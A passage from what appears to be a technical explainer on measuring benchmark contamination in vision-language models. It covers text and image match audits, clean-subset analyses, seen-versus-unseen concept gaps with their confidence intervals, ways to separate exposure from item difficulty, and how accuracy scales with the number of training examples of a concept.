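| MMMU | 47 | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| MMMU-Pro | 23 | 1.3% | 0.01% |
| MME | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| HallusionBench | 0 | 0% | 0% |

If the 47 matches are spread evenly over MMMU, they could account for at most 0.4 points of the 15-point difference. MME may have zero matches partly because its questions end with "Please answer yes or no", which few users would type.

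Their check covers only text. About 15% of the conversations use pictures from a preset bank, which draws on ChartQA, DocVQA and TextVQA among other datasets. Users wrote their own questions about these pictures, so a text search would rarely flag the conversations even if the picture came from a benchmark. None of those three datasets was among the four benchmarks in the check, but anyone testing the model on DocVQA would also need an image search.

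The DatologyAI Team searched for items from 62 evaluations in a training corpus based on MAmmoTH-VL, an open instruction-tuning collection with about 10 million single-image examples. They flagged 0.19% of the training documents and removed them before training. VQAv2 accounted for the most flagged documents (0.071% of the corpus), followed by MathVista (0.064%) and OCR-VQA (0.025%). All three share image sources with common training sets.

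These rates don't show that VisionArena is cleaner than LAION, or that the DatologyAI corpus is cleaner than both, mainly because a rate depends on its denominator. If 500 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions each have one copy in a training set of 10 million examples, half of the benchmark is contaminated, but the copies make up only 0.005% of the training set. A rate of 0.19% of training documents can therefore mean very little contamination of the 62 evaluations or a great deal. In Chou and colleagues' table, the same 23 matches are 1.3% of MMMU-Pro and 0.01% of the conversations.

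| Source | What counts as a match | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | CLIP image similarity above 0.9 | up to 84.46% | benchmark images |
| Yang and colleagues | similar image whose caption gives the answer | up to 33.13% | benchmark items |
| Chou and colleagues | question similarity of at least 0.8 | 0% to 1.3% | benchmark questions |
| The DatologyAI Team | image and text both match | 0.19% | training documents |

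The match rules differ as well. In the first row, a similar-looking photograph counts as a match, while the last row usually requires the same picture with nearly the same words. The two image thresholds, 0.9 and 0.95, are not comparable because they are used with different encoders. For a seen-unseen test, the useful figure is the share of benchmark items with a copy in the fine-tuning set, because c in the formula above is a share of benchmark items.

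### Shared source datasets

Some benchmarks overlap with training data because their makers assembled them from older datasets. MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about pictures, is one example. Laurençon and colleagues found that at least 6.6% of its questions use images from the training portions of academic datasets that developers often include in fine-tuning. In 2.2% of questions, both the image and the question were identical or very similar to a training example. A search that requires both to match would therefore miss the questions that share only an image, which make up at least 4.4% of the benchmark.

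They also found a problem that a search for copies would miss. At least 6.1% of MathVista's questions ask for the age gap between two people in a picture. A model can rarely work this out from their faces, and Laurençon and colleagues consider such questions especially difficult without exposure to similar ones in training. KVQA, an older question-answering dataset, contains many variants of this question, so a model fine-tuned on it has an advantage on MathVista even if the two datasets share no images.

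A concept split would count all these age-gap questions as seen, because their main visible concept is "person", which occurs in nearly every fine-tuning set. If a model had been trained on KVQA, its higher accuracy on these questions would widen the seen-unseen gap, even though familiarity with people in pictures didn't cause the improvement. If the questions also have skill labels, the tester can remove the age-gap questions and check whether the seen-unseen gap remains.

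Training on another part of the benchmark's dataset can also teach a model which answer format scores well. VQAv2 expects answers of one or two words. Laurençon and colleagues note that GPT-4V scored 77.2 on it, while MM1-3B-Chat, a much smaller model with some VQAv2 examples in its fine-tuning data, scored 82.0. They attribute such differences to the benchmark's answer format. They advise developers to exclude benchmark images from fine-tuning data, but a model fine-tuned on VQAv2's training set would still learn the format, because that set uses different images.

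Sometimes the names of the fine-tuning datasets are all that a developer discloses. *Diffusion Instruction Tuning* (2025), which introduces a fine-tuning method called Lavender, compares models on this basis. For each pair of fine-tuning dataset and benchmark, the overlap score is:

- 3 if the benchmark's own dataset is explicitly part of the fine-tuning data;
- 1 if the two share a source, such as COCO, or involve images collected from the web;
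- 0 if there is no known overlap.

Lavender's fine-tuning data had one of the lower overlap scores, close to LLaVA-1.5's, while some stronger models had higher ones. This suggests that part of those models' lead may come from training on data similar to the benchmarks, but Lavender's developers call the analysis ad hoc and qualitative.

The score is the same whether a training set contains a benchmark's test questions or only its official training portion. Lavender's fine-tuning data include 30,000 examples from OCR-VQA, which is also one of its benchmarks. That pair scores 3 whether or not any test question is among those examples. Two datasets built on COCO score 1 whether they share all their photographs or none. The score also does not reflect how many examples overlap, undisclosed data, or overlap in pretraining, which the developers set aside to focus on fine-tuning. A tester can use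 the score to decide where to search for copies first, but cannot get c from it.

### A medical audit with a manual check

Match rates from an image search are hard to interpret unless someone looks at the matches. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) compared test images from three medical benchmarks with 1.85 million figures from PMC-OA-beta, a public collection taken from biomedical papers. They inspected every image their detector flagged in one of the benchmarks, SLAKE-En, a set of English questions about X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. They say that nearly every open pretraining mixture with biomedical content includes PMC-OA-beta, so their search concerns pretraining data, but a match doesn't prove that a particular model trained on the figure.

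The audit used two encoders from the SigLIP family, which match images with text much as CLIP does. To set the thresholds, Xu and colleagues took 5,000 figures from the collection and measured the distance from each to its nearest neighbour among the rest. They set each encoder's threshold so that only 1% of these distances fell below it, which gave 0.0180 for B-16 and 0.0154 for the larger SO400M. They also searched the collection for matches to paintings and everyday photographs, which should have none among medical figures.

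| Images searched for | Flagged with B-16 | Flagged with SO400M |
|---|---|---|
| SLAKE-En | 19.8% (19 images) | 4.2% (4 images) |
| VQA-RAD, questions about radiology images | 4.88% (22 of 451) | 0.89% (4 of 451) |
| Paintings | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 |
| Everyday photographs | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 |

PathVQA, the third benchmark, whose images come from pathology textbooks, had almost no matches.

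The rate for SLAKE-En changes almost fivefold with the encoder, although the same 1% rule set both thresholds. Both percentages are based on few images, since the test set has only about 96 distinct ones. The paper's abstract contrasts SLAKE-En with a rate below 0.9% for VQA-RAD, but that figure is for SO400M, and B-16 flagged 4.88%. With either encoder, the SLAKE-En rate is between four and five times the VQA-RAD rate, but this ratio compares a share of images in SLAKE-En with a share of VQA-RAD's 451 test questions. Counted by question, 247 of SLAKE-En's 1,061 are flagged, or 23.3%.

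The two encoders together flagged 20 distinct SLAKE-En images. Xu and colleagues compared each one with its nearest PMC figure. Every pair showed the same kind of scan from the same angle, such as a frontal chest X-ray, but 19 of the 20 showed different patients, with different anatomy, side markers and dates. The remaining pair might be a true duplicate, but Xu and colleagues say it would take a radiologist or a record of where the images came from to settle this. In two cases, a single PMC figure was the nearest neighbour of two different SLAKE-En images, which also suggests resemblance rather than copying.

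A stricter threshold would not have fixed this, because the closest pair (distance 0.0124) shows two different patients, while the possible duplicate is slightly further apart (0.0128). The thresholds came from the whole collection, and chest X-rays resemble one another far more than most medical figures do. The paintings and photographs could not have revealed the problem, because they only show that the detector does not flag non-medical pictures. A better control would be X-rays known to be absent from the collection.

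If the tester of a concept test removed every flagged item as a copy, the seen group would lose some of the items that best represent learning from other examples. A chest X-ray of another patient, for instance, is a false match, but it is also a good training example of the concept "chest X-ray".

Xu and colleagues then checked whether the overlap helped the models. They measured the average per-token log-probability each model gave the correct answer, and compared the 247 flagged questions with the 814 others. This amounts to a seen-unseen comparison split by image, using likelihood instead of accuracy. A positive difference means the flagged questions were easier for the model.

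| Model | Flagged minus unflagged, in nats per token |
|---|---|
| CheXagent, a chest X-ray specialist | −0.22 |
| InternVL3 | −0.14 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | +0.27 |
| BLIP-2, a general model used as a baseline | +0.03 |

BLIP-2 dates from 2023 and has no documented training on medical questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that any advantage is smaller than the ordinary variation between models. The differences are positive for some models and negative for others, which supports this conclusion. But Qwen2.5-VL's difference is nine times BLIP-2's, and with BLIP-2 as the only baseline, it is hard to tell how much such differences vary by chance. On questions with a closed set of answers, where a memorised image should help most, all the differences were within 0.15.

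The audit also tried three detectors that need no training data, only the probabilities that a model assigns to the benchmark's answers. One tests whether a model assigns higher probability to the benchmark file's released order than to shuffled ones, as it may if it trained on the file. Xu and colleagues shuffled the saved scores of individual items 10,000 times instead of running the models on reordered text, so their version detects any link between an item's position and its score. On PathVQA, LLaVA-OneVision gave a positive result (p = 0.002), but so did BLIP-2 (p = 0.0016), probably because the file groups questions by source slide. BLIP-2 did not give a positive result on SLAKE-En, where Qwen2.5-VL did (p = 0.0005), or on a public copy of OmniMedVQA, where all five of the other models tested did. That copy contains only a training portion, so developers may have trained on it openly.

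The remaining two detectors compare models with one another, and both failed. They look for items that are surprisingly easy for one model relative to others, or for easy items that two models share. CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision had the same 25 easiest items on SLAKE-En, which looked like a sign of shared training data until Xu and colleagues added BLIP-2 and found that it had the same 25. Most of these items have very short answers, such as "yes" or the name of an organ, and can be easy for models that have not trained on them. Xu and colleagues advise against using either detector without a baseline model that cannot have trained on the benchmark.

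They recommend treating the OmniMedVQA copy as contaminated, and inspecting SLAKE-En's flagged images or giving them less weight before reporting a score. They consider VQA-RAD the safest of the benchmarks they examined. None of the four main models gave a positive result on VQA-RAD's file order, but its rate of image matches is low only with the stricter encoder.

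## Splitting the score into seen and unseen concepts

Once the tester has labelled every item and set the copies aside, the comparison takes only a few lines of arithmetic. If A_seen is the model's accuracy on seen items and A_unseen its accuracy on unseen items, the seen-unseen gap is

Δ = A_seen − A_unseen

How much exposure could have raised the published score depends on this gap and on how many items are seen. With p as the share of seen items, the overall accuracy is

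A_all = p × A_seen + (1 − p) × A_unseen

Subtracting A_unseen from both sides gives

A_all − A_unseen = p × Δ

The product pΔ is the published score minus the score on unseen items. It estimates inflation, the part of the score due to exposure.

Suppose a VLM answers 576 of 800 seen items correctly (72%) and 132 of 200 unseen items (66%). Its overall accuracy is 70.8%. The gap Δ is 6 points and the share of seen items p is 0.8, so pΔ is 4.8 points. If exposure caused the whole gap, the model would have scored 66% without it, and the published score is 4.8 points too high. If exposure caused only part of the gap, the published score is too high by less than that.

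The 4.8-point ceiling holds only if the training data didn't help the model on unseen items and the seen items aren't harder to begin with. The first condition failed in Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR experiment, where contamination helped both halves of the benchmark about equally.

When p is tiny, the gap has little effect on overall accuracy. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions for Visually Grounded Understanding* (2026) trains an image-text matching model on web data and reports a manual check that confirmed 15 training images among 25,417 evaluation images, or 0.06%. At that share, even a gap of 100 points would move overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

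### Clean-subset analyses from 2020 to 2024

The method comes from earlier work on contamination in pretraining data, mostly for text-only models. Those studies split benchmarks by copied text or images, and none split by concept.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. They had tried to remove benchmark text from its training data, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. So they scored GPT-3 again on a "clean" subset of each benchmark. An item was clean if it shared no run of N words with any training document, and "dirty" otherwise. N was between 8 and 13 for most benchmarks. If the clean score was close to the full score, the leaked text had probably made little difference.

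Their figures for PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, fit the formula above.

| PIQA items | Number | GPT-3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty | 526 | 89.9% |
| Clean | 1,312 | 79.3% |
| All | 1,838 | 82.3% |

The gap is 10.6 points and the dirty share is 28.6%, so pΔ is 3.0 points, which matches the difference between 82.3% and 79.3%. PIQA was one of the few benchmarks with a noticeable drop. A quarter of the benchmarks had more than half of their items flagged, yet most clean scores were nearly the same as the full ones. Many of the flagged items had not leaked in a way that would help a model answer them. In DROP, a reading test, more than 90% of the items were flagged because the training data contained the passages, but it contained none of the questions or answers.

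In 2021 the developers of FLAN, an instruction-tuned language model, followed the same procedure with a larger pretraining corpus. They also found that clean subsets did not generally score lower.

Radford and colleagues (2021) ran the first large test of this kind on a vision-language model, CLIP, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They searched CLIP's 400 million pretraining pairs for near-duplicates of the images in 35 evaluation datasets. For each dataset, they reported accuracy on all images minus accuracy on those without a match. Nine datasets had no detected overlap, and the median overlap was 2.2%. Including the matching images rarely shifted accuracy by more than 0.1 points, and the largest increase was 0.6 points, on Birdsnap, a dataset of bird photographs.

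Those small shifts can come from larger gaps. Birdsnap had 12.1% overlap, so its shift of 0.6 points implies a gap of about 5 points between duplicated and clean images. Country211, which asks where a photograph was taken, had the most overlap (21.5%) but a shift of only 0.2 points, which implies a gap of about 1 point. Radford and colleagues suggest that the duplicates gave CLIP little help because their captions often didn't mention the location.

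Meta continued the practice in its reports on the Llama language models. *Llama 2* (2023) compared clean and dirty subsets and found signs of a benefit on only two benchmarks, HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) lists gaps of 7.4 points on HellaSwag and 9.8 points on MMLU's humanities questions for the largest Llama 2 model. Since only 8.4% of HellaSwag's items were dirty, the 7.4-point gap accounts for about 0.6 points of the overall HellaSwag score.

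*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) calls the full score minus the clean score the "estimated performance gain", which is the same quantity as pΔ. The developers looked for shared runs of eight tokens and chose, for each benchmark, how much of an item had to match for it to count as contaminated. They found high contamination and a high estimated gain on PIQA and HellaSwag. On Natural Questions, they classed 52% of the items as contaminated but found virtually no effect on the score.

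In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) studied how to choose that cut-off. They gave each item a contamination score between 0 and 1, tried every cut-off, and kept the one at which the estimated gain was largest relative to its standard error. A cut-off near zero flags items for meaningless fragments such as "a mosaic with chips of", which dilutes the flagged group with uncontaminated items. With cut-offs chosen this way, they estimated gains of 18 points on the programming benchmark HumanEval and 25 points on Big Bench Hard for the largest Llama 1 model. They conclude that model developers had often underestimated the effect of contamination.

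The same procedure could also overstate the gain from contamination. Singh and colleagues assume that a better measure of contamination shows a larger gain, but so would a measure that happened to flag easy items. The largest of many noisy estimates also tends to be too large. Someone testing concept overlap faces a similar temptation to choose the split with the largest gap, because the "any" and "all" rules, the tagger's threshold and the breadth of the concepts all change the split. They can avoid this by fixing these choices before looking at the scores, or by reporting the gap under every rule they tried.

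### How precisely a benchmark can measure the gap

In CLIP's datasets, the exposed group was usually small and the clean group large. Splitting a common benchmark by concept tends to produce the reverse, because most everyday concepts occur in a large fine-tuning set. The unseen group is then small, so chance can greatly affect the accuracy measured on it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats benchmark questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. On that view, an accuracy A measured on n independent questions has a standard error of √(A(1 − A)/n). The seen and unseen items are separate groups, so their squared standard errors add up:

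SE(Δ) = √(A_seen(1 − A_seen)/n_seen + A_unseen(1 − A_unseen)/n_unseen)

For the invented benchmark,

SE(Δ) = √(0.72 × 0.28/800 + 0.66 × 0.34/200) = √(0.000252 + 0.001122) ≈ 0.037

The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 6 ± 1.96 × 3.7 points, or about −1.3 to 13.3 points. Multiplying both ends by p gives an interval for the inflation of about −1.0 to 10.6 points. The data are compatible with no gap and with a gap twice as large as the one measured.

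The 200 unseen items contribute 82% of the squared standard error, so adding seen items would hardly narrow the interval. With the same two accuracies and 800 seen items, the tester would need about 330 unseen items for the interval to exclude zero.

Singh and colleagues' test leads to a similar conclusion. They divide the estimated gain by σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores on the full benchmark and N is the number of clean items. Here the result is 4.8/3.2 = 1.5, below the usual cut-off of 1.96.

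Scores on very small groups can be misleading. Only 38 of the 7,353 items in QuAC, a reading benchmark, were clean for GPT-3, and it scored 54.1 on them, compared with 44.3 on the whole set. *Lost in Inference* (2024) reports that the estimated gain was also erratic when few clean items remained. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the normal approximation behind these intervals is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions. A tester with 40 unseen items should use a method made for small samples, such as an exact binomial interval for each group's accuracy or a Bayesian model. Radford and colleagues used exact binomial intervals for CLIP because their groups of duplicates were often small.

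#### Several questions about one concept

The calculation so far assumes the questions are independent. They rarely are in a concept split, because several questions usually test the same concept. A model that can't recognise an ocarina will probably fail most questions about ocarinas, so ten such questions provide less information about the model than ten questions about ten different objects.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a term for the similarity of scores within a group of related questions:

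SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

Here s_ic is the score on question i about concept c, and s̄ is the average score. Suppose every concept has m questions and the scores of any two questions about the same concept have correlation ρ. Each product in the sum is then ρσ² on average, where σ² is the variance of a single score. A concept has m(m − 1) ordered pairs of questions, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) also writes the term, and there are n/m concepts. The added term therefore comes to (m − 1)ρσ²/n, and

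SE²_clustered = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A benchmark with n questions, m per concept, and a within-concept correlation of ρ is as informative as one with n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent questions. With 10 questions per concept and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 200 unseen questions are equivalent to about 105 independent ones. If the seen questions have the same structure, the 800 are equivalent to about 421. The interval for the gap widens to about −4 to 16 points, and the tester would need roughly 930 unseen questions for it to exclude zero.

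The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the tester should estimate the actual value from the scores. The effect of clustering can be much larger. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only 10% larger.

Whether to cluster standard errors depends on what the tester wants to claim. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) argues that clustering is right when the groups in the sample stand for a larger population of groups. The 200 unseen items in the example cover only 20 concepts. The ordinary standard error is enough for a claim about only those 20. The tester needs the wider interval for a claim about how the model handles concepts missing from its fine-tuning data in general, because the 20 are then a sample of many more.

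### Why seen and unseen items may differ in difficulty

A precise gap can still have a cause other than exposure. Nobody assigns concepts to a fine-tuning set at random. They get in because people photograph them often and ask about them often, and such concepts may be easier or harder for other reasons. In symbols,

Δ = E + D

where E is the effect of exposure and D is the gap that the model would show if it had trained on none of the concepts.

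Seen items can be easier for several reasons. Common objects tend to have familiar names and distinctive shapes, while a rare object may differ from similar ones only in detail, as a heron does from an egret. Concepts that are common in a fine-tuning set are usually common in pretraining data too, so the model may already recognize them reliably before fine-tuning.

Seen items can be harder than unseen ones for reasons unrelated to exposure. A benchmark's questions about people and cars often use crowded street scenes and ask for counts or positions, while its only question about an ocarina may be "What is this?" beside a large, clear photograph. If the added difficulty lowers the score on seen items by 6 points and exposure raises it by 6, the gap between seen and unseen scores is zero and the test misses a real effect.

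Both cases occurred in earlier clean-subset analyses. Most of the anagram puzzles that Brown and colleagues flagged were trivial ones such as "kayak", which is the same word backwards. Removing them made the remaining set harder, so the clean score fell although nothing had leaked. In CLIP's results for Kinetics-700, a set of video frames, accuracy was about 20 points lower on duplicated images than on clean ones. Many of the duplicates were black frames from scene transitions, which are impossible to classify.

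Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they could not be sure the clean items came from the same distribution as the rest. But many of the score shifts were close to zero, and they thought it unlikely that memorisation and difficulty had cancelled out on so many benchmarks. That argument works across dozens of benchmarks, but a tester with only one has to account for differences in difficulty directly.

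### Ways to separate exposure from difficulty

#### Matching

The simplest remedy is to compare seen and unseen items that are alike in other respects, such as the skill they require, the answer format, the size of the object and the number of other objects in the picture. The invented benchmark shows how much this can matter. Suppose its items ask either for a colour or for a count:

| Skill | Seen items correct | Unseen items correct |
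|---|---|---|
| Naming a colour | 468 of 600 (78%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |
| Counting | 108 of 200 (54%) | 54 of 100 (54%) |
| All | 576 of 800 (72%) | 132 of 200 (66%) |

Within each kind of item, the model scores the same on seen and unseen items. The 6-point gap arises entirely because half of the unseen items ask for a count, compared with a quarter of the seen ones.

Matching removes only the differences the tester measured. If unseen objects also tend to be blurred or half hidden, and nobody recorded that, the matched groups still differ. Human accuracy could be a broader measure of difficulty. Radford and colleagues asked five people to identify the breeds of cats and dogs in 3,669 photographs, and the breeds that were hardest for CLIP tended to be hard for the people too. But what is hard for people doesn't always match what is hard for models, and collecting human answers for a whole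 benchmark is expensive.

Some unseen items will have no good match among the seen items. Dropping them makes the comparison fairer, but the result then applies only to the kinds of item that occur in both groups.

#### Regression

A regression uses all the items and adjusts for several differences at once. For answers that are right or wrong, a common choice is logistic regression:

log(P_i/(1 − P_i)) = b₀ + b₁ × seen_i + b₂ × counting_i + b₃ × size_i + …

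P_i is the probability that the model answers item i correctly, seen_i is 1 for a seen item and 0 for an unseen one, and the other terms describe the item. The coefficient b₁ measures the difference between seen and unseen items that match on those other terms. In the table above, it would be zero. Adding a random term for each concept accounts for several questions sharing a concept, as clustering does.

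Neither regression nor matching can adjust for a difference that nobody measured. Regression also assumes that its equation has the right form. If all the small objects in a benchmark are unseen and all the large ones are seen, there is no data on how the model does on small seen objects, so the estimate of b₁ comes entirely from extrapolation. Matching would reveal this problem because no items would match, but a regression program may still return an estimate.

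#### A reference model

The third approach lets another model measure the difficulty. The tester runs a reference model that has not trained on the fine-tuning set in question, sorts its answers by the same labels, and subtracts its gap:

estimated effect of exposure = Δ_tested − Δ_reference

If the reference model scores 5 points higher on the seen items than on the unseen ones, exposure can explain only 1 point of the 6-point gap. With p = 0.8, the possible inflation falls from 4.8 points to 0.8. Unlike matching, this comparison can account for kinds of difficulty that nobody recorded, as long as they affect both models equally.

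Brown and colleagues made an early argument of this kind about PIQA. A model 25 times smaller than GPT-3, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop on the clean subset, so they suspected that the dirty items were easier rather than memorised, perhaps because the people who wrote the benchmark had copied them from web pages. They could not prove this, so they marked GPT-3's PIQA score with an asterisk. The smaller model was also an imperfect reference, since it had trained on the same kind of data and might have memorised some items itself.

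A good reference model differs from the tested one only in its exposure. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026), a study of text-only models, comes close to this. It trained contaminated models on general instructions plus a few leaked benchmark items, and compared each with a clean model trained on the same number of examples but no benchmark items. For a VLM, the equivalent would be a model with the same image encoder and language model but a fine-tuning set that lacks the concepts counted as seen. Building one means training a model, and a retraining experiment would then take little extra work. In one such experiment, *DataComp-LM* (2024) removed overlapping text and found no fall in scores.

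Most testers will have to use a model that someone else trained, and three assumptions then need checking.

- The reference model has not learned the seen concepts from its own fine-tuning data. If it has, part of its 5-point gap is also an effect of exposure, and subtracting it removes some of what the tester wants to measure.
- Difficulty affects both models to the same degree. A weak model that guesses on a four-option benchmark gets about 25% of each group right and shows no gap, however much the groups differ in difficulty. A model near 100% has the same problem.
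- The two models handle the question format equally well. Otherwise a difference in how they answer counting questions, for example, may look like a difference in exposure.

Subtracting a second gap can also add noise. Both models answer the same items, so the tester can use Miller's paired comparison, taking the difference between the models' scores on each item and comparing the average difference on seen items with the average on unseen items. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the remaining 1 point has the same standard error as the original gap, 3.7 points, and a 95% interval of about −6 to 8 points. If the two gaps are treated as independent, the interval widens to about −9 to 11 points. Either way, 200 unseen items are too few to distinguish a small effect of exposure from none.

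### A real case: MindVLM's split by image

In *MindVLM*, Yin, Wang and Ding (2026) compared images that were in a VLM's fine-tuning data with images that were not, rather than comparing seen and unseen concepts. MindVLM uses brain scans of a person looking at a photograph to select which parts of it a VLM attends to when writing a caption. They tested it with LLaVA-1.5 on 1,000 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a collection of brain scans. The photographs came from COCO, so LLaVA-1.5 might have captioned some of them well because it had trained on them.

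They checked each test image's COCO ID against LLaVA-1.5's public fine-tuning list and found 232 of the 1,000 images there. They then scored the captions of those 232 images separately from those of the other 768, both for LLaVA-1.5 with the whole image and for MindVLM. CIDEr measures how closely a caption agrees with several human captions of the same image, and BLEU@4 depends on exact matches of four words in a row.

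| Measure | Model | Seen (232) | Unseen (768) | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | LLaVA-1.5 | 49.27 | 64.21 | −14.94 (−23.21 to −6.15) |
| CIDEr | MindVLM | 38.83 | 59.65 | −20.82 (−27.53 to −13.85) |
| BLEU@4 | LLaVA-1.5 | 11.74 | 13.19 | −1.45 (−3.94 to +1.17) |
| BLEU@4 | MindVLM | 10.91 | 12.54 | −1.63 (−3.64 to +0.56) |

Both models had lower CIDEr scores on the seen images, whereas memorisation would have produced higher ones. A model that reproduced stored captions should also have matched more four-word sequences, but neither model's BLEU@4 score differed significantly between seen and unseen images.

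Yin and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence that memorised COCO material improved the captions or favoured MindVLM. They decline to interpret the size or direction of the gap because the seen images were probably harder. They say LLaVA's fine-tuning images came from richly annotated scenes with many objects, which are difficult to caption. The photographs were also cropped for the brain-scan experiment, and cropping a crowded scene is more likely to remove an object that the human captions mention.

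This caution is justified, because a large negative D explains the CIDEr gap more plausibly than the idea that training on a photograph made LLaVA-1.5 about 15 points worse at describing it. Such a D could hide a benefit from exposure. If the seen images were 20 points harder, for example, exposure would have added 5 points and the gap would still be −15. The BLEU@4 result is also consistent with a small benefit, since LLaVA-1.5's interval extends to +1.17.

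The count of 232 also looks too low. LLaVA-1.5's list includes about 83,000 VQAv2 conversations, one for each COCO training image. The Natural Scenes Dataset's photographs come from a COCO release with only about 123,000 labelled images, so more than half of the test images should be on the list. If the matching missed many of them, the "unseen" group contains images that LLaVA-1.5 was trained on, and the comparison is weaker than it appears in the table.

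Some of the remedies would be feasible here. Yin and colleagues measured how many objects each photograph lost to cropping, so a tester could match seen and unseen images on that figure and on the number of objects. They also ran MindVLM with Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 but did not split those results into seen and unseen concepts. Either model could serve as a reference, but only if it had not trained on the same photographs. LLaVA-1.5's image encoder, CLIP, may also have trained on them, since its pretraining data is private.

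Splitting the same 1,000 images by concept would probably put almost all of them in the seen group, leaving too few unseen images to measure a gap. More than half of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning examples use COCO photographs, so nearly every common object in the 768 "unseen" images probably appears somewhere in the fine-tuning set.

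## How accuracy changes with the number of training examples of a concept

Splitting concepts into seen and unseen treats a concept with one training example the same as a concept with ten thousand. The pretraining counts from Udandarao and colleagues show how much accuracy can vary among seen concepts. The table gives the average classification accuracy of three CLIP models on concepts grouped by the number of matching image-caption pairs in each model's pretraining data.

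| Matching pairs found | CC-12M (12 million pairs) | LAION-400M, smaller model | LAION-400M, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | 47.4% | 60.4% |
| 1–10 | 25.6% | 46.4% | 58.9% |
| 10–100 | 32.1% | 50.5% | 62.4% |
| 100–1,000 | 45.7% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 57.1% | 65.0% | 76.7% |

The smaller LAION-400M model's accuracy is 1 point lower on seen concepts with 1 to 10 training examples than on unseen concepts, but almost 18 points higher on seen concepts with 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The accuracy gap between seen and unseen concepts for this model would therefore depend mostly on how many training examples the benchmark's seen concepts have.

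The LAION-400M models also get about half or more of the answers right on concepts with no hits. Some of these concepts probably occur in the data, for example in photographs whose captions don't name them. The models may also have learned from related concepts, such as other species of bird. Lucky guesses probably explain little of this, since models trained on the much smaller CC-3M score only 4% to 5% on concepts with no hits.

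### The log-linear relation

Udandarao and colleagues tested ten CLIP models, each trained on one of four collections, on the 17 classification datasets and on two retrieval datasets, which ask a model to match images with captions. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training examples n:

A(n) ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

Here b is the gain from a tenfold increase in examples. They found a similar relation between concept frequency and the quality of pictures from 24 image generators.

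In the table, the smaller LAION-400M model gains 18.6 points over three tenfold steps, so b is about 6.2. Going from 10 examples to 100 takes 90 more examples, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 9,000 more for about the same gain. If the line continued, raising accuracy from 65% to 90% would take four tenfold steps, so a concept with 3,000 examples would need 30 million. The relation is only approximate, since the three steps in the table add 4.1, 5.4 and 9.0 points, and it has to flatten before accuracy reaches 100%.

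The reported correlations are statistically significant (p < 0.05). The pattern held for different prompts and retrieval measures, and for counts based on captions alone or images alone. However, Udandarao and colleagues fitted each line to averages over many concepts of similar frequency and left out frequency ranges with very few concepts. The lines therefore predict average accuracy for a group of concepts much better than accuracy on any single concept. For CC-3M and CC-12M, accuracy also dips among concepts with more than 10,000 examples. Udandarao and colleagues suspect that the dip comes from words with several meanings, such as "watch", and broad concepts, such as "dog", whose test images vary widely.

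### Near-copies and difficult concepts

A concept with many training examples is also more likely to have near-copies of its test images among them. To check whether these near-copies caused the trend, Udandarao and colleagues took LAION-200M, a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, and removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test data. A CLIP model trained on the remaining 150 million pairs scored substantially lower, but its accuracy still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency. The similar images therefore raised scores but did not explain the trend. However, the appendix describes the removed images as similar to ImageNet's validation set, so near-copies from the other test sets may have remained.

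Rare concepts may also be harder. Concept frequencies in the four collections have correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 with one another, so largely the same concepts are rare in all of them. Models trained on any of the collections will therefore score badly on a concept that is both rare and hard. To address this, Udandarao and colleagues repeated the analysis on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million computer-generated image-caption pairs with a deliberately different mix of concepts, and found the same trend. This is evidence that difficulty is not the whole explanation. However, the generated images may show rare concepts badly, since the image generators they tested often failed on rare concepts such as the ocarina.

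They also built a test set called Let It Wag! from 290 of the rarest concepts, using photographs found online after January 2023 to limit overlap with training data. OpenAI's ViT-L-14 version of CLIP scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 45.3% on Let It Wag!, while the strongest model they tested had a much smaller drop, from 83.4% to 71.9%. Many of the 290 concepts are bird species or aircraft models that are hard to tell apart from similar ones, so the drop reflects difficulty as well as rarity. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) uses the same test set to evaluate a training method meant to help with rare concepts.

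### Pretraining exposure and fine-tuning exposure

Pretraining could explain why a VLM succeeds on concepts that its fine-tuning set lacks. If fine-tuning and pretraining examples affect accuracy equally, with b = 6.2, a concept with 10,000 pretraining examples would gain only 0.03 points from 100 fine-tuning examples, because log₁₀(10,100) is barely larger than log₁₀(10,000). A concept with 10 pretraining examples would gain 6.5 points. Common concepts would therefore show almost no seen-unseen gap, even with 100 fine-tuning examples each.

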